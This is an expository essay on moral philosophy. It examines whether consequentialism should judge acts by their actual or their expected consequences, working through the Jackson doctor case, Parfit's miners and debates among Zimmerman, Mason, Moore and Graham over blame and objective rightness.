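# Actual, Expected and Evidence-Relative Consequences: What Consequentialism Should Evaluate, and Whether Machines Can Compute It

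## What does it mean to judge an act by its actual or its expected consequences?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in Britain between the 1780s and 1900. They held that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone's pleasure and pain equally. Some later consequentialists count knowledge or friendship as good in itself, and some assess rules or motives instead of single acts.

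Act consequentialism judges each act directly by its consequences. An act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent has better consequences. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentialism* adds that if two acts tie for best, either is permissible, and that the good consequences must be what ultimately makes the act permissible. Someone who thought that acts are wrong because God forbids them, and that God forbids every act that doesn't have the best available consequences, would approve the same acts without being a consequentialist.

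This leaves open whether the consequences that count are the ones that in fact follow, however remote and surprising, the ones that were likely, or the ones the agent foresaw. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, one of which is that only actual consequences matter. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can drop that one and keep the others. C. D. Broad (1914) was already asking whether actual or probable consequences are the ethically relevant ones.

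### Four acts and five tests

Sinnott-Armstrong illustrates the differences with short cases. In one, Alice meets a runaway teenager who asks for money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one and puts the teenager on the bus. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine whether an act is right, Alice acted wrongly, since the teenager would have lived had she refused. Opponents of classic utilitarianism think this result is absurd enough to refute the theory. Some utilitarians accept the result and add that Alice deserves no blame.

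The other cases concern a family and some rotten meat. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, though he would easily have noticed if he had been paying attention. His wife Carol does notice, but she does not want to buy more meat, so she serves it and hopes that nobody will fall ill. Their son Don knows too little about food to realise that rotten meat makes people sick, and he gives some to his little sister. In each case whoever eats the meat gets sick. The verdict on each act depends on which bad consequences can make an act wrong:

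| | Actual | Objectively likely | Foreseeable by the agent | Foreseen | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Don | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Bob | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Carol | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |

In each case, two neighbouring tests give different verdicts. The bus crash happened but was never likely. The sister's illness was likely, and a better-informed person would have predicted it, but Don could not. Bob could have foreseen the harm but did not. Carol foresaw it but did not intend it. The test of intended consequences looks too lenient, since it clears a parent who knew the meat was bad and served it to avoid buying something else. Don's case is harder to judge, because the meat was dangerous all along but he could not have worked that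 out from what he knew.

### Expected value

"Likely" is still a crude test. A disaster can be unlikely and yet bad enough to rule an act out, and a probable benefit can be too small to matter. Most philosophers who give up actual consequences therefore turn to expected value, which takes in both how good an outcome would be and how probable it is. Rachael Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes the quantity as a weighted average: take each possible outcome of an act, weight its value by the probability that the act will lead to it, and add up the results. For an act A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on:

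EV(A) = P(O₁ | A) × V(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × V(O₂) + …

Here V(O₁) is the value of the first outcome and P(O₁ | A) is its probability if the agent does A. The formula comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, where V usually measures how far an outcome satisfies the agent's own desires. A consequentialist instead uses V to measure the outcome's value for everyone.

Alice's choice will serve as an example, with invented numbers. Let there be two outcomes: the teenager gets home safely (value 100) or comes to serious harm (value −1,000). With a bus ticket the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. Without one, the teenager has to hitchhike or sleep rough, and they are 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

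- buying the ticket: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 99.9 − 1 = 98.9
- refusing: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = 90 − 100 = −10

Buying the ticket has a much higher expected value than refusing, so by that standard Alice should buy it. But she cannot know that the bus will crash, or that a teenager she turned away would find a safe lift home. Given these facts, the actual value of buying the ticket is −1,000 and the actual value of refusing is 100, so the ranking reverses. An act's actual value here is the value of what would in fact follow if the agent did it, so even an act that nobody performs has one.

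Adding up possible outcomes may seem odd, since only one of them will happen. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), suggests a way to picture the sum. Suppose an act gives Smith a four-in-five probability of enjoying ice cream and a one-in-five probability of toothache. We can then imagine five people just like Smith, four eating ice cream and one with toothache, and compare that scene with the one the alternative act would produce. In Alice's case, we would compare a thousand teenagers of whom one is harmed with a thousand of whom a hundred are.

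Smart also warns against confusing "maximizing the probable benefit", which is the aim, with probably maximizing the benefit. An act with a nine-in-ten probability of a gain of 10 and a one-in-ten probability of a loss of 1,000 will probably turn out better than doing nothing. But its expected value is 9 − 100 = −91, so doing nothing is the better choice. Calculating expected value also requires knowing how much better one total situation is than another, whereas a ranking would be enough if the results of each act were certain.

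The formula leaves open what kind of probability goes into it, and the word has several senses, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains. Three of them matter for the dispute over consequences:

- Chance is how likely an outcome is in the world, whatever anyone knows or thinks.
- Evidential probability is how strongly a given body of evidence supports the claim that the outcome will occur.
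- Credence is how confident a particular person is that it will.

When Don hands over the meat, the chance that his sister will fall ill is high. His evidence gives that outcome little support, and his credence in it may be close to zero. A neighbour who knows about food poisoning has strong evidence for it. So the same act can have several expected values, and anyone who says that acts should maximize expected value still has to say which one they mean.

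### Criterion and decision procedure

An old complaint against utilitarianism is that it would have people work out all the consequences of each act, for every person and for all time, before acting. In *Act-utilitarianism: Account of Right-Making Characteristics or Decision-Making Procedure?* (1971), R. Eugene Bales argued that critics who make such complaints fail to distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a series of steps an agent can follow to reach a choice. Someone can offer a criterion of rightness without offering a decision procedure.

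The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses investing to show how a standard for judging acts can differ from a procedure for choosing them. Total return determines how good a stock investment is, but "buy whatever will have the highest total return" is useless advice, and the best procedure may be to buy an index fund. Similarly, the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight, but golfers plan their shots without calculating forces. The classic utilitarians held much the same view of their own principle. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculus before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that the end which supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end at which people consciously aim.

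By the act-utilitarian criterion, it is wrong to stop and calculate consequences if doing so would have worse results than acting at once. Calculation takes time, and people miscalculate, often in their own favour. In Smart's example, a man sees someone drowning and jumps in without stopping to ask whether the swimmer is a dangerous criminal or whether timid onlookers might have heart attacks, because he knows that it is almost always right to save a drowning person.

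A moral theory can be true even if nobody can use it. If an act's actual value makes it right, it does so whether or not anyone finds out what that value is. Showing that nobody can calculate the value therefore does not show that the criterion is false. But an agent who cannot apply the criterion needs some other way to decide, and the criterion can help to choose one only if someone can tell which decision procedures lead to good results. Not every utilitarian separated the criterion from deliberation, either. Smart presented his as a criterion of rational choice, meant to help people who are deliberating choose among the actions open to them.

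Fred Feldman describes two ways philosophers have used expected value to try to answer the charge that utilitarianism is impractical. Some replace actual value with expected value in the utilitarian principle itself, and their theories are called "expectable consequentialism". Others keep the principle as it was and add a decision procedure that uses expected value. Feldman doubts that either approach succeeds.

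### Three views of rightness

The choice between actual and expected value stems from a more general disagreement about how rightness relates to what the agent knows. There are three main positions.

Objectivism is the view that an act's rightness depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. Objectivist consequentialists usually judge an act by its actual value, though some use the chances of different outcomes. Subjectivism is the view that rightness depends on what the agent actually believes, however careless or ill-founded those beliefs are. Prospectivism lies between the two. It is the view that rightness depends on which act has the best prospects given the agent's evidence, and prospectivists usually measure this by expected value.

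In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman describes a physician who can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first would in fact be best, she believes the second would be best, and the evidence available to her, which she has not fully used, points to the third. Objectivism implies that she ought to give the first, subjectivism the second and prospectivism the third.

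Zimmerman rejects the suggestion that "ought" simply has three senses here, which would leave nothing to argue about. He replies that a conscientious physician who heard "objectively this one, subjectively that one, prospectively the other" would still want to know which drug to give, since she can give only one. That demand seems fair, at least from someone who has to act. The dispute also extends beyond consequentialism, because any theory that ranks an agent's options, for instance by respect for rights, must rank them as they are, as they seem to the agent or as the evidence indicates they are.

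The terminology in the literature is misleading. The encyclopedia's label "objective consequentialism" covers both theories based on actual consequences and theories based on objectively probable ones. Portmore uses "subjective consequentialism" for any theory that ranks outcomes by their expected value, including ones that a prospectivist would accept.

The contrast goes back at least to Sidgwick, whose book was first published in 1874. He distinguished "subjective" from "objective" rightness and defined utilitarianism as a theory of the objective kind. He also observed that only an observer, not the person deciding what to do, can separate what that person believes to be right from what really is right. In 1912 G. E. Moore argued that rightness depends on actual consequences, and he answered cases like Alice's by distinguishing whether an act is wrong from whether the person who did it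 deserves blame.

In a lecture twenty years later, "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (1932, reprinted in 2002), H. A. Prichard attacked objectivism about duty in general. One of his examples is a driver about to turn from a side road into a main road. If duty depends on the facts, she has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. If she slows and finds the road empty, she should conclude that she was mistaken in thinking she had to. Prichard thought this conflicts with how people ordinarily think about precautions. He also denied that there are probabilities "in nature", which would mean that objectivists could not appeal to chances instead. W. D. Ross had accepted objectivism, but in "The General Nature of What Is Right", a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he reported that Prichard's lecture had converted him to the subjective view.

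Smart called an act "right" if it in fact has the best results and "rational" if it is likely to have them on the evidence available to the agent. On that usage, Alice acted rationally but did the wrong thing. In 1991 Frank Jackson argued for expected value with the example of a doctor who must choose between a safe partial cure and two other drugs, one of which cures completely while the other kills. Zimmerman, Feldman and Elinor Mason (in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*) have since discussed versions of this example.

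One question in this literature is whether we should judge an act by the value that would in fact result from it or by its expected value, and if the latter, whose evidence we should use. The other is whether anyone, human or machine, can compute an act's expected value in the time available for choosing it.

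## How can it be right to do what is certainly not best?

In Alice's case, an unlucky bus crash makes the act with the best prospects differ from the best act. Many consequentialists turned towards expected value because of cases that don't depend on bad luck. In these cases, the agent knows before she acts that the sensible option is not the best one, but choosing it still seems right. Philosophers often call them Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson, although he was not the first to describe one.

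### Buttons, floodgates and drugs

Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, put an early version in an endnote. His book asks how several people can together produce the best results when each has to allow for what the others do. Two of its characters, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone. In the endnote Whiff has a third option, "override", and the results have these values:

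| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 10 |
| Whiff overrides | 9 | 9 |

Whiff thinks Poof is as likely to push as not. Pushing and not pushing then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while overriding is worth 9 whatever Poof does. Whiff should therefore override, although overriding cannot be the best act, because it would be better to push if Poof pushes and not to push if Poof doesn't. Regan treated this as a minor point. Some of his practical advice has people give up on the best possible result, and he wanted to reassure readers that any sensible way of applying a consequentialist theory will sometimes do the same.

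Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, cited Regan's note and replaced the units of value with lives. Floodwater is rising around some trapped miners, and rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which of two shafts the men are in. Closing the first gate saves ten men if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine men wherever they are. On the evidence, the two shafts are equally likely, so closing either of the first two gates saves five men in expectation. The rescuers ought to close the third gate, even though they know that closing one of the other gates would save one more man.

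Parfit used the case to separate two kinds of rightness. An act is objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do if she knew all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Although Parfit calls the second kind subjective, it is a form of prospectivism, because he does not let unreasonable beliefs justify an act. He regarded objective rightness as a moral theory's ideal but thought it had little practical importance. People deciding what to do cannot aim at the truth instead of at what they have reason to believe, because they cannot tell the two apart.

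The most famous version is in Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is "minor but not trivial". She has read the literature carefully and believes that one drug is very likely to relieve the condition but will not cure it completely. Of two other drugs, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jackson thinks Jill should obviously prescribe the first drug.

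Jackson also drew a stronger conclusion than his predecessors Regan and Parfit, who kept the objective standard and set a practical one beside it. He held that the sense of "ought" in which the doctor ought to prescribe the partial cure is the one central to ethics.

### The doctor's odds

Jackson gave no numbers. Michael Zimmerman later supplied some, which Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, sets out in a table. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. Prescribing nothing leaves the patient permanently ill, which counts as 0. Zimmerman also makes the partial cure certain to work, where Jackson had called it very likely. If each of the two gambles has an even chance of being the cure, the case looks like this:

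| | First gamble is the cure | Second gamble is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| First gamble | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Second gamble | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial cure has by far the highest expected value, yet in each column one of the gambles has a better outcome. This depends on the doctor knowing that exactly one of the two drugs is lethal. If each drug independently had a fifty-fifty chance of killing, there would be a one-in-four chance that both were lethal, in which case the partial cure would be the best option.

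Now suppose that the doctor learns something that favours one of the gambles. Let p be the probability that this drug cures, so that 1 − p is the probability that it kills. Its expected value is

50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

This exceeds 40 only when p is above 140/150, or about 0.93. At p = 0.9 the drug is worth 35, so the doctor should still prescribe the partial cure, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug and 90 per cent sure that the one she is refusing is.

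That sounds less strange if we imagine, as Smart does, many copies of the same person. If 100 patients like John take the favoured drug, we can expect 90 to recover completely and 10 to die, for a total value of 4,500 − 1,000 = 3,500. If they all take the partial cure, the total is 4,000, which is higher because curing 90 people's skin complaints completely rather than partially does not make up for ten deaths.

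If anything, these numbers favour the gambles too much, since they make death only twice as bad as a complete cure is good. On these numbers, the doctor should gamble whenever the risk of death is below one in fifteen, and hardly anyone would accept that risk to get rid of a rash. If death counted as −10,000, the risk would have to be below about one in a thousand. The verdict on the original case does not depend on the exact numbers. Holly Smith notes Zimmerman's point that a wide range of plausible values and probabilities favours the partial cure.

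Two simple rules give the wrong answer here. "Do what is best" rules out the partial cure however the facts turn out, and it requires the doctor to prescribe whichever gamble is the cure, which she cannot identify. She can apply "Do what is most likely to be best", but Parfit rejected that rule as too simple. The partial cure has no chance of being best, so under this rule she would have to give one of the gambles. At even odds she would toss a coin to choose between them, and at p = 0.9 she would give the favoured drug.

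Both rules depend only on which act ranks first, not on how far the others fall short. If the doctor gives the partial cure, she misses the best outcome by 10, and if she gives the wrong drug, by 150, but both rules count these as equal failures. Expected value reflects the size of the shortfall. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman begins with a rough version of prospectivism, on which an agent ought to do what is "probably the best option", and warns that it will need adjusting. His later version requires the act with the greatest "expectable value", a form of expected value that also allows for the agent's uncertainty about what is valuable.

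Other rules handle these cases just as well, though. Under maximin, the agent chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which also means overriding, closing the third gate and prescribing the partial cure. Mason thinks maximin may sometimes be more appropriate than expected value, for example when the risks fall mostly on one person or group. The two rules would conflict if Parfit's third gate saved only four men. Closing one of the other gates would then save five in expectation, but an agent following maximin would still close the third gate because it is certain to save four. The doctor's case therefore gives a reason not to ignore how bad the possible outcomes are, but it doesn't establish that the right way to take them into account is to multiply values by probabilities and add up.

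### Jackson's argument from guidance

Even against objectivism, the case on its own only appeals to intuition, as Mason points out. Most people feel that the doctor should prescribe the partial cure, and prospectivism implies the same. Someone who lacks the intuition, or who thinks it is about something other than rightness, need not be persuaded. In 1986 Fred Feldman described a case with the same structure and concluded that the doctor ought to prescribe whatever would actually be best.

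Jackson did offer a reason for taking the intuition seriously, which Mason quotes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ethical theory must give agents a guide to action.
2. Nothing can guide an agent unless she has it in mind, at least "in some appropriate sense".
3. The fact that an act would have the best results need not be present to the agent's mind. One of the two gambles has this feature, but the doctor does not know which.
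4. So that fact is not in itself a guide to action, and a theory of rightness that mentions nothing else is incomplete as an ethical theory.

The doctor does have beliefs about what each drug might do, which Jackson represents as probabilities. The values come from consequentialism's ranking of outcomes, which he takes to describe what people ought to desire. The agent's beliefs and the desires she ought to have together determine an expected value for each act, and the right act is the one with the highest.

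Anyone who separates criteria of rightness from decision procedures, as Bales did, can reject the first premise. Mason, who shares Jackson's conclusion, has a different complaint, which is that "guide" is too vague to support it. At one extreme, a guide is an instruction that nobody could fail to follow, such as how to cross a room and turn a door handle. At the other are instructions like "balance magnanimity and justice correctly", which only the wise could use. If a theory has to guide each particular agent, expected value will often fail too, because some people cannot work out what a reasonable person would expect. If it is enough for the theory to guide someone reasonably competent, then individual agents may still be left without help, and the demand for guidance no longer gives prospectivism any independent support. (Holly Smith develops this kind of worry into a parallel case against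 expected value.)

### What Jackson wanted the theory for

Jackson uses the doctor example to answer the "nearest and dearest" objection that consequentialism leaves no room for the special concern people have for their families and friends. Michael Smith, in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, takes the worry to be that if many people set out to maximize value impartially, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living.

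Jackson replies that people can predict the effects of their actions on a small group they know well much better than their effects on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a present for a friend is worth 8 if it suits her, which is 90 per cent likely, while one for a stranger is worth 10 if it suits him, which is only 50 per cent likely, and that a present that doesn't suit is worth nothing. The expected values are 7.2 and 5, so even someone who cares equally about everyone should give the present to her friend. A theory based on actual value cannot take account of this difference in probability, because it ranks the presents only by how they would in fact turn out.

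How much partiality this justifies depends on the facts. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2003) describes Jackson's claims about the moral efficiency of everyone looking after their own as "bold", and instead asks what kind of world we would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who in it we would be. Jackson's reply also does not cover every case. In Michael Smith's example, Bloggs can give $100 to his child or to a stranger, and he believes the stranger would get slightly more out of it. Since Bloggs takes himself to know what each would gain, giving to the stranger also has the higher expected value, so if he may still choose his child, ignorance is not the reason.

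Jackson also wanted to answer Bernard Williams, who had argued that consequentialism faces a dilemma. Either it has no implications for how people should think, and so makes no distinctive difference to the world, or it requires them to think like consequentialists, which may itself have bad results. Heydari Fard (2018) explains Jackson's answer in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*. An agent who believes that calculating would go badly must assign it a low expected value, so on Jackson's theory she should not calculate. She also need not want to maximize expected value. The doctor should want her patient to be well, and adding a desire to maximize expected value would be "double counting". She need not even deliberate, since a person who acts spontaneously still has beliefs, even though she has not reviewed them.

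Heydari Fard objects that Jackson's theory lets luck back in through the agent's desires. On her reading, Jackson moved away from actual results partly because it seems unfair to blame people for results they cannot control. But his theory requires people's desires to match the true ranking of outcomes, and much of what shapes our desires is also outside our control. A doctor who grew up among callous people may have beliefs as accurate as Jill's and still care too little about whether her patient dies.

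The objection has force only if wrong acts are always blameworthy. Heydari Fard thinks Jackson has to be read as assuming this, and acknowledges that not everyone does. Without the assumption, Jackson could say that the callous doctor acts wrongly when she gambles, and leave open how much she is to blame.

### Zimmerman's argument from conscientiousness

W. D. Ross had already argued that no act can be obligatory unless it is reasonable to do it. To illustrate, Zimmerman imagines the doctor throwing a cloth over her drugs, reaching underneath and picking one at random. Even if she happens to pick the best treatment, she has acted unreasonably. But Zimmerman thinks the argument is weak as it stands, because an objectivist can insist that there is always a reason to do what is best, whether or not the agent is aware of it.

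His own argument relies on a claim about character. Reconstructed from Holly Smith's account, it has four steps:

1. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong.
2. A conscientious doctor in this case would deliberately prescribe the partial cure.
3. If objectivism were true, prescribing the partial cure would be wrong, and the doctor could tell that it was, since she knows that one of the gambles is better.
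4. So objectivism is false.

The first step has some intuitive support. A review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks on how odd it would be for the doctor to think "I know this is wrong, but . . ." as she hands over the safe drug. Objectivists can reply that she may knowingly do a small wrong to avoid the risk of doing a much greater one.

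Zimmerman's argument must also assume that a conscientious doctor who knew the truth about morality would still prescribe the partial cure. Conscientious people can hold mistaken moral theories, so a doctor who had never heard of objectivism could prescribe it without hesitation even if objectivism were true. Holly Smith tests the argument by varying how confident the doctor is. If the doctor's evidence supports objectivism to a degree of 0.9998, she should still prescribe the partial cure, because a gamble might kill her patient, although she is then almost certain that she is acting wrongly. The same is true at 0.99998. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may sometimes risk doing wrong. Smith asks why that person may run the risk however close it comes to certainty, but may not do the same thing once she believes outright that it is wrong.

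This seems a serious difficulty. We would ordinarily say that a person who is 99.998 per cent sure of something believes it, so Zimmerman cannot easily keep the first step unless he can explain what changes at certainty.

Mason doubts that the idea of a conscientious person can settle the matter. Such a person will do what she thinks best after trying hard to assess the situation, which fits subjectivism as well as any other view. Ideally, she would hope in one sense to do what is actually best, and in another to do what is rational. Neither what she does nor what she hopes to do supports prospectivism over objectivism.

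### Mason's argument from rightness and goodness

Mason's own argument starts with goodness, which is what consequentialists care about. Goodness belongs to states of affairs and does not depend on who brings them about, but rightness can depend on the agent's position. For example, "Save the drowning child" requires different things of a person on the bank and a person in a boat. So an act's rightness could also depend on what the agent is in a position to know, and Mason argues that it must when rightness is based on goodness.

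Mason compares the doctor to a tennis player with three strategies. One is sure to win her a lot of points but not the match. Of the other two, one will win the match easily and the other will lose it badly, and she does not know which is which. She should gamble, because in tennis points are worth nothing unless they lead to victory. A moral theory could have the same structure. On the theory Mason calls "bestness fetishism", only the greatest possible amount of good counts, so the doctor should gamble too. Consequentialists, however, care about how much good there is. A partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one, so they have a reason not to gamble away the partial cure.

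Her other comparison is with a company that uses computer programs to choose its investments. If the directors care only about how much money they make, they will want programs that weigh possible gains against possible losses, using whatever data people have entered. They would be irrational to ask for a program that acts only when it is certain of the largest possible gain, or one that always picks the investment most likely to produce that gain.

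Some moral theories leave no room for this kind of compromise. Mason imagines an agent who has to press one of three buttons. The first will kill one person. One of the other two will kill a thousand and the other will kill nobody, but the agent cannot tell which is which. Someone who holds that killing is forbidden whatever the consequences can only tell the agent to kill no one, because on that view there is no second best. A consequentialist can tell the agent to press the first button, because deaths are bad and more deaths are worse. In Mason's view, the demand to take risk into account comes from the goal of promoting the good, and a theory with a different goal may lack it.

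This explains the verdict on the doctor's case better than a bare appeal to intuition. It also leaves a use for the objective notion, under the name "best". If the doctor later discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that one of the gambles would have been best, and she can use the discovery next time. Mason thinks she doesn't need to add that the gamble would have been right.

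But an objectivist need not care only about which act is best. She can rank the doctor's acts by the good they would actually do, with the cure at 50, the partial cure at 40, no treatment at 0 and the lethal drug at −100. This ranking places the partial cure close to the cure and killing the patient far below everything else, so it reflects amounts of goodness, as Mason asks, without mentioning risk. However, the doctor can't learn from it which drug to prescribe. To show that this is a defect in an account of rightness, Mason needs her further claim that rightness is "an instruction to an agent", adapted to the agent's position as far as the aim of the instruction allows. That claim is close to the demand for guidance that she criticized in Jackson, and an objectivist who distinguishes rightness from advice will not accept it.

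## Can an act be wrong when the agent is not to blame for it?

Objectivists who separate rightness from advice usually separate it from blame as well. G. E. Moore did so in 1912 when answering what he thought was the most serious objection to judging acts by their actual consequences. Suppose a man takes every possible care to choose the best act, but an accident he could not have foreseen makes it turn out badly. The objection is that it may seem outrageous to call his act wrong. Moore replied that we would naturally say the man is not to blame, and that this gives us no reason to add that he acted rightly.

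Moore thought the two judgements were about different acts. To call someone blameworthy is to say that it would be right to blame them, and blaming is a separate act with its own consequences. Reproaching Alice for putting the teenager on the bus would upset her without helping her choose better, since she will know no more about the bus next time. So the original act can be wrong, and blaming her for it can be wrong too.

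The objection is harder to meet while the agent is still choosing, because if all the evidence favours one course, it seems that he ought to take it. Moore agreed that we would say so, and with justification, but people are often justified in saying something false because it was very probably true when they said it. If the favoured course would turn out worse, then it was never true that the agent ought to take it, although he would deserve severe blame for taking any other. Moore accepted the paradox that a person may deserve the strongest condemnation for choosing an act that is actually right.

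This explanation does not carry over to the doctor's case. It relies on the favoured act being probably the best one, and the doctor knows for certain that the partial cure is not the best. "She ought to give the partial cure" can't be a reasonable guess that happens to be false, because on Moore's view she can already tell that it is false. The distinction between wrongness and blame does still apply, and it yields these verdicts:

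| | Actual value | Objectivist verdict | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cure | 40 | wrong | no |
| The gamble that cures | 50 | right | yes |
| The gamble that kills | −100 | wrong | yes |
| No treatment | 0 | wrong | yes |

The only right act in the table is one for which the doctor would deserve blame, and the only blameless act is wrong.

Peter Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), tries to make such results seem less strange by arguing that blameless wrongdoing is common. If I walk off with your jacket because it looks exactly like mine, I violate your rights, but indignation would be out of place if I had no way of knowing it was yours. He treats a more drastic case the same way. Chen can help Gomez look for her wallet by switching on a light, but she doesn't know that the switch is wired to a bomb that will kill twenty people. An objectivist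 will say that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, but that she would be to blame only if she didn't, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to give easy, harmless help.

Unlike Moore, Graham takes a person to be blameworthy for an act if guilt, resentment or indignation would be an appropriate response to it, whether or not blaming her would do any good. This seems an improvement. On Moore's account, a doctor who, on her last day before retirement, gambled with a patient's life might escape blame because she has no future patients whom blame could protect.

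The jacket example is persuasive partly because the owner has a claim to the jacket. He can ask for it back, and he might expect an apology. A patient whose rash has mostly cleared has no comparable complaint against the doctor who gave him the partial cure. An objectivist who calls her act wrong needs another explanation of why it is wrong.

### Small wrongs and grave ones

Graham had offered such an account in a 2010 article, which Holly Smith examines in detail in *Moral Decision Guides* (2022). On this account, some objective wrongs are more serious than others, and killing the patient would be far more serious than curing him only partially. A conscientious doctor will therefore give the partial cure, knowing that this is wrong, because each alternative that might be right might also kill him. Graham thus rejects the first step in Zimmerman's argument, the claim that a conscientious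 person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.

The partial cure is certain to fall short of the best available act by 10. Each gamble has an even chance of falling short by 0 or by 150, an average of 75. Giving no treatment falls short by 50. If the gravity of a wrong is the size of this shortfall, the doctor who wants to do as little wrong as possible, on average, should give the partial cure.

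In a case like hers, this measure always favours the same act as expected value. The best available outcome is worth 50 whichever gamble is the cure, so an act's expected shortfall is 50 minus its expected value. An objectivist consequentialist can therefore recommend everything that a prospectivist recommends while still calling the act wrong. Graham's defence doesn't depend on this measure, though. Someone who thinks it much worse to kill a patient than to forgo an equal amount of good could give killing extra weight, which would strengthen the case for the partial cure.

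Treating wrongness as a matter of degree also helps with the difficulty Smith raised for Zimmerman about the step from near certainty of acting wrongly to full certainty. Suppose the partial cure falls short by 10 if objectivism is true and by nothing if prospectivism is true, and that the two theories' wrongs can be measured on one scale. Its expected shortfall is 9.998 if the doctor is 99.98 per cent sure of objectivism, and 10 if she is certain of it. A gamble falls short by 75 in expectation if objectivism is true. If prospectivism is true, it falls short by 65, the gap between its expected value and that of the partial cure. The partial cure therefore has a much smaller expected shortfall at either level of confidence, and Graham has no sudden change to explain. This removes an argument against objectivism but doesn't show that objectivism is true.

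Graham calls his defence of objectivism qualified. He thinks none of the arguments against it is conclusive, but that if one succeeded, wrongness would depend partly on the facts and partly on how things look to the agent. He counts Jackson's and Zimmerman's views as mixed in this way, because Jackson relies on the true values of outcomes and Zimmerman makes wrongness depend on which options the agent really has.

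### The "ought" that recommends the partial cure

Smith's main objection to Graham is that objectivism ranks acts only by the facts and contains nothing about risk. Graham agrees that the doctor ought to give the partial cure, but this leaves open what sort of "ought" it is.

In 2010 he answered that this "ought" is pragmatic, meaning that it connects means with ends. The doctor wants to avoid serious wrongdoing, and given that aim and her probabilities, the correct decision theory favours the partial cure. The devil could use the same "ought" to tell himself to cause a plague rather than an earthquake because the plague would bring more suffering. If the doctor gives one of the risky drugs in a moment of weakness, she may think, before she learns the result, that she ought to have given the partial cure. That thought sounds moral only because her aims are moral.

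Smith raises two objections to this. First, Graham rejects having both an objective and a subjective moral "ought" because someone who has to act needs one answer, yet he accepts both an objective and a subjective pragmatic "ought". The doctor must then deal with both of these as well as the moral prohibition. Second, and more damagingly, what a person morally ought to do does not depend on whether she cares about morality. A doctor who is indifferent to her patients ought to give the partial cure just as much as a conscientious one, but an "ought" tied to her own aims might lead to a different choice.

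Graham later changed his account to meet this point. On the revised account, the doctor ought to give the partial cure in the sense that doing so would be rational if she had the aims we think she ideally should have, those of a morally conscientious person. Smith replies that there are many ideals, and that a financial adviser who says the doctor ought to buy more bonds has a different one in mind. If the ideal here is a moral one, the "ought" is moral too, and Graham has readmitted the subjective moral "ought" he wanted to avoid.

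Smith herself thinks that a moral theory needs two tiers, with principles of objective rightness at the top and, below them, moral guides for people who are uncertain which acts those principles require. Whether a person is to blame for an objectively wrong act then depends partly on whether she believed it was also subjectively wrong. Smith describes two people who both choose the act with the greatest expected utility. Liz believes that act utilitarianism is the true account of right and wrong and uses expected utility to apply it, while Ned may believe that expected utility itself makes acts right. In the doctor's place they would both give the partial cure, but afterwards only Liz would have to say that she had done something wrong.

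Ingmar Persson, in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* (2008), seeks a compromise between Moore and Jackson. He argues that we ought to do what maximizes actual value but ought to try to do what maximizes expected value. The doctor therefore ought to give the drug that cures, and ought to try to give the partial cure. These claims are consistent because doing differs from trying. But if she tries to give the partial cure, she will almost certainly succeed, and then she will not have done what she ought to do. She can meet both requirements only if she gives the curing drug by mistake. She can at least use the advice about trying, since all she can settle by deliberating is what to try to do.

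Richard Chappell doubts that much separates the two sides. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), he gives each "ought" a different role. The objective "ought" identifies the best decision, the one an ideal observer would hope the agent makes. The subjective "ought" identifies the most sensible decision given her evidence, and if she departs from it, she has failed in some way as an agent. A conscientious doctor ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, but she decides by asking what is subjectively best because that gives her the best prospect of achieving it. Chappell suspects that objectivists are stressing what the doctor ultimately cares about, while subjectivists are stressing how she should decide.

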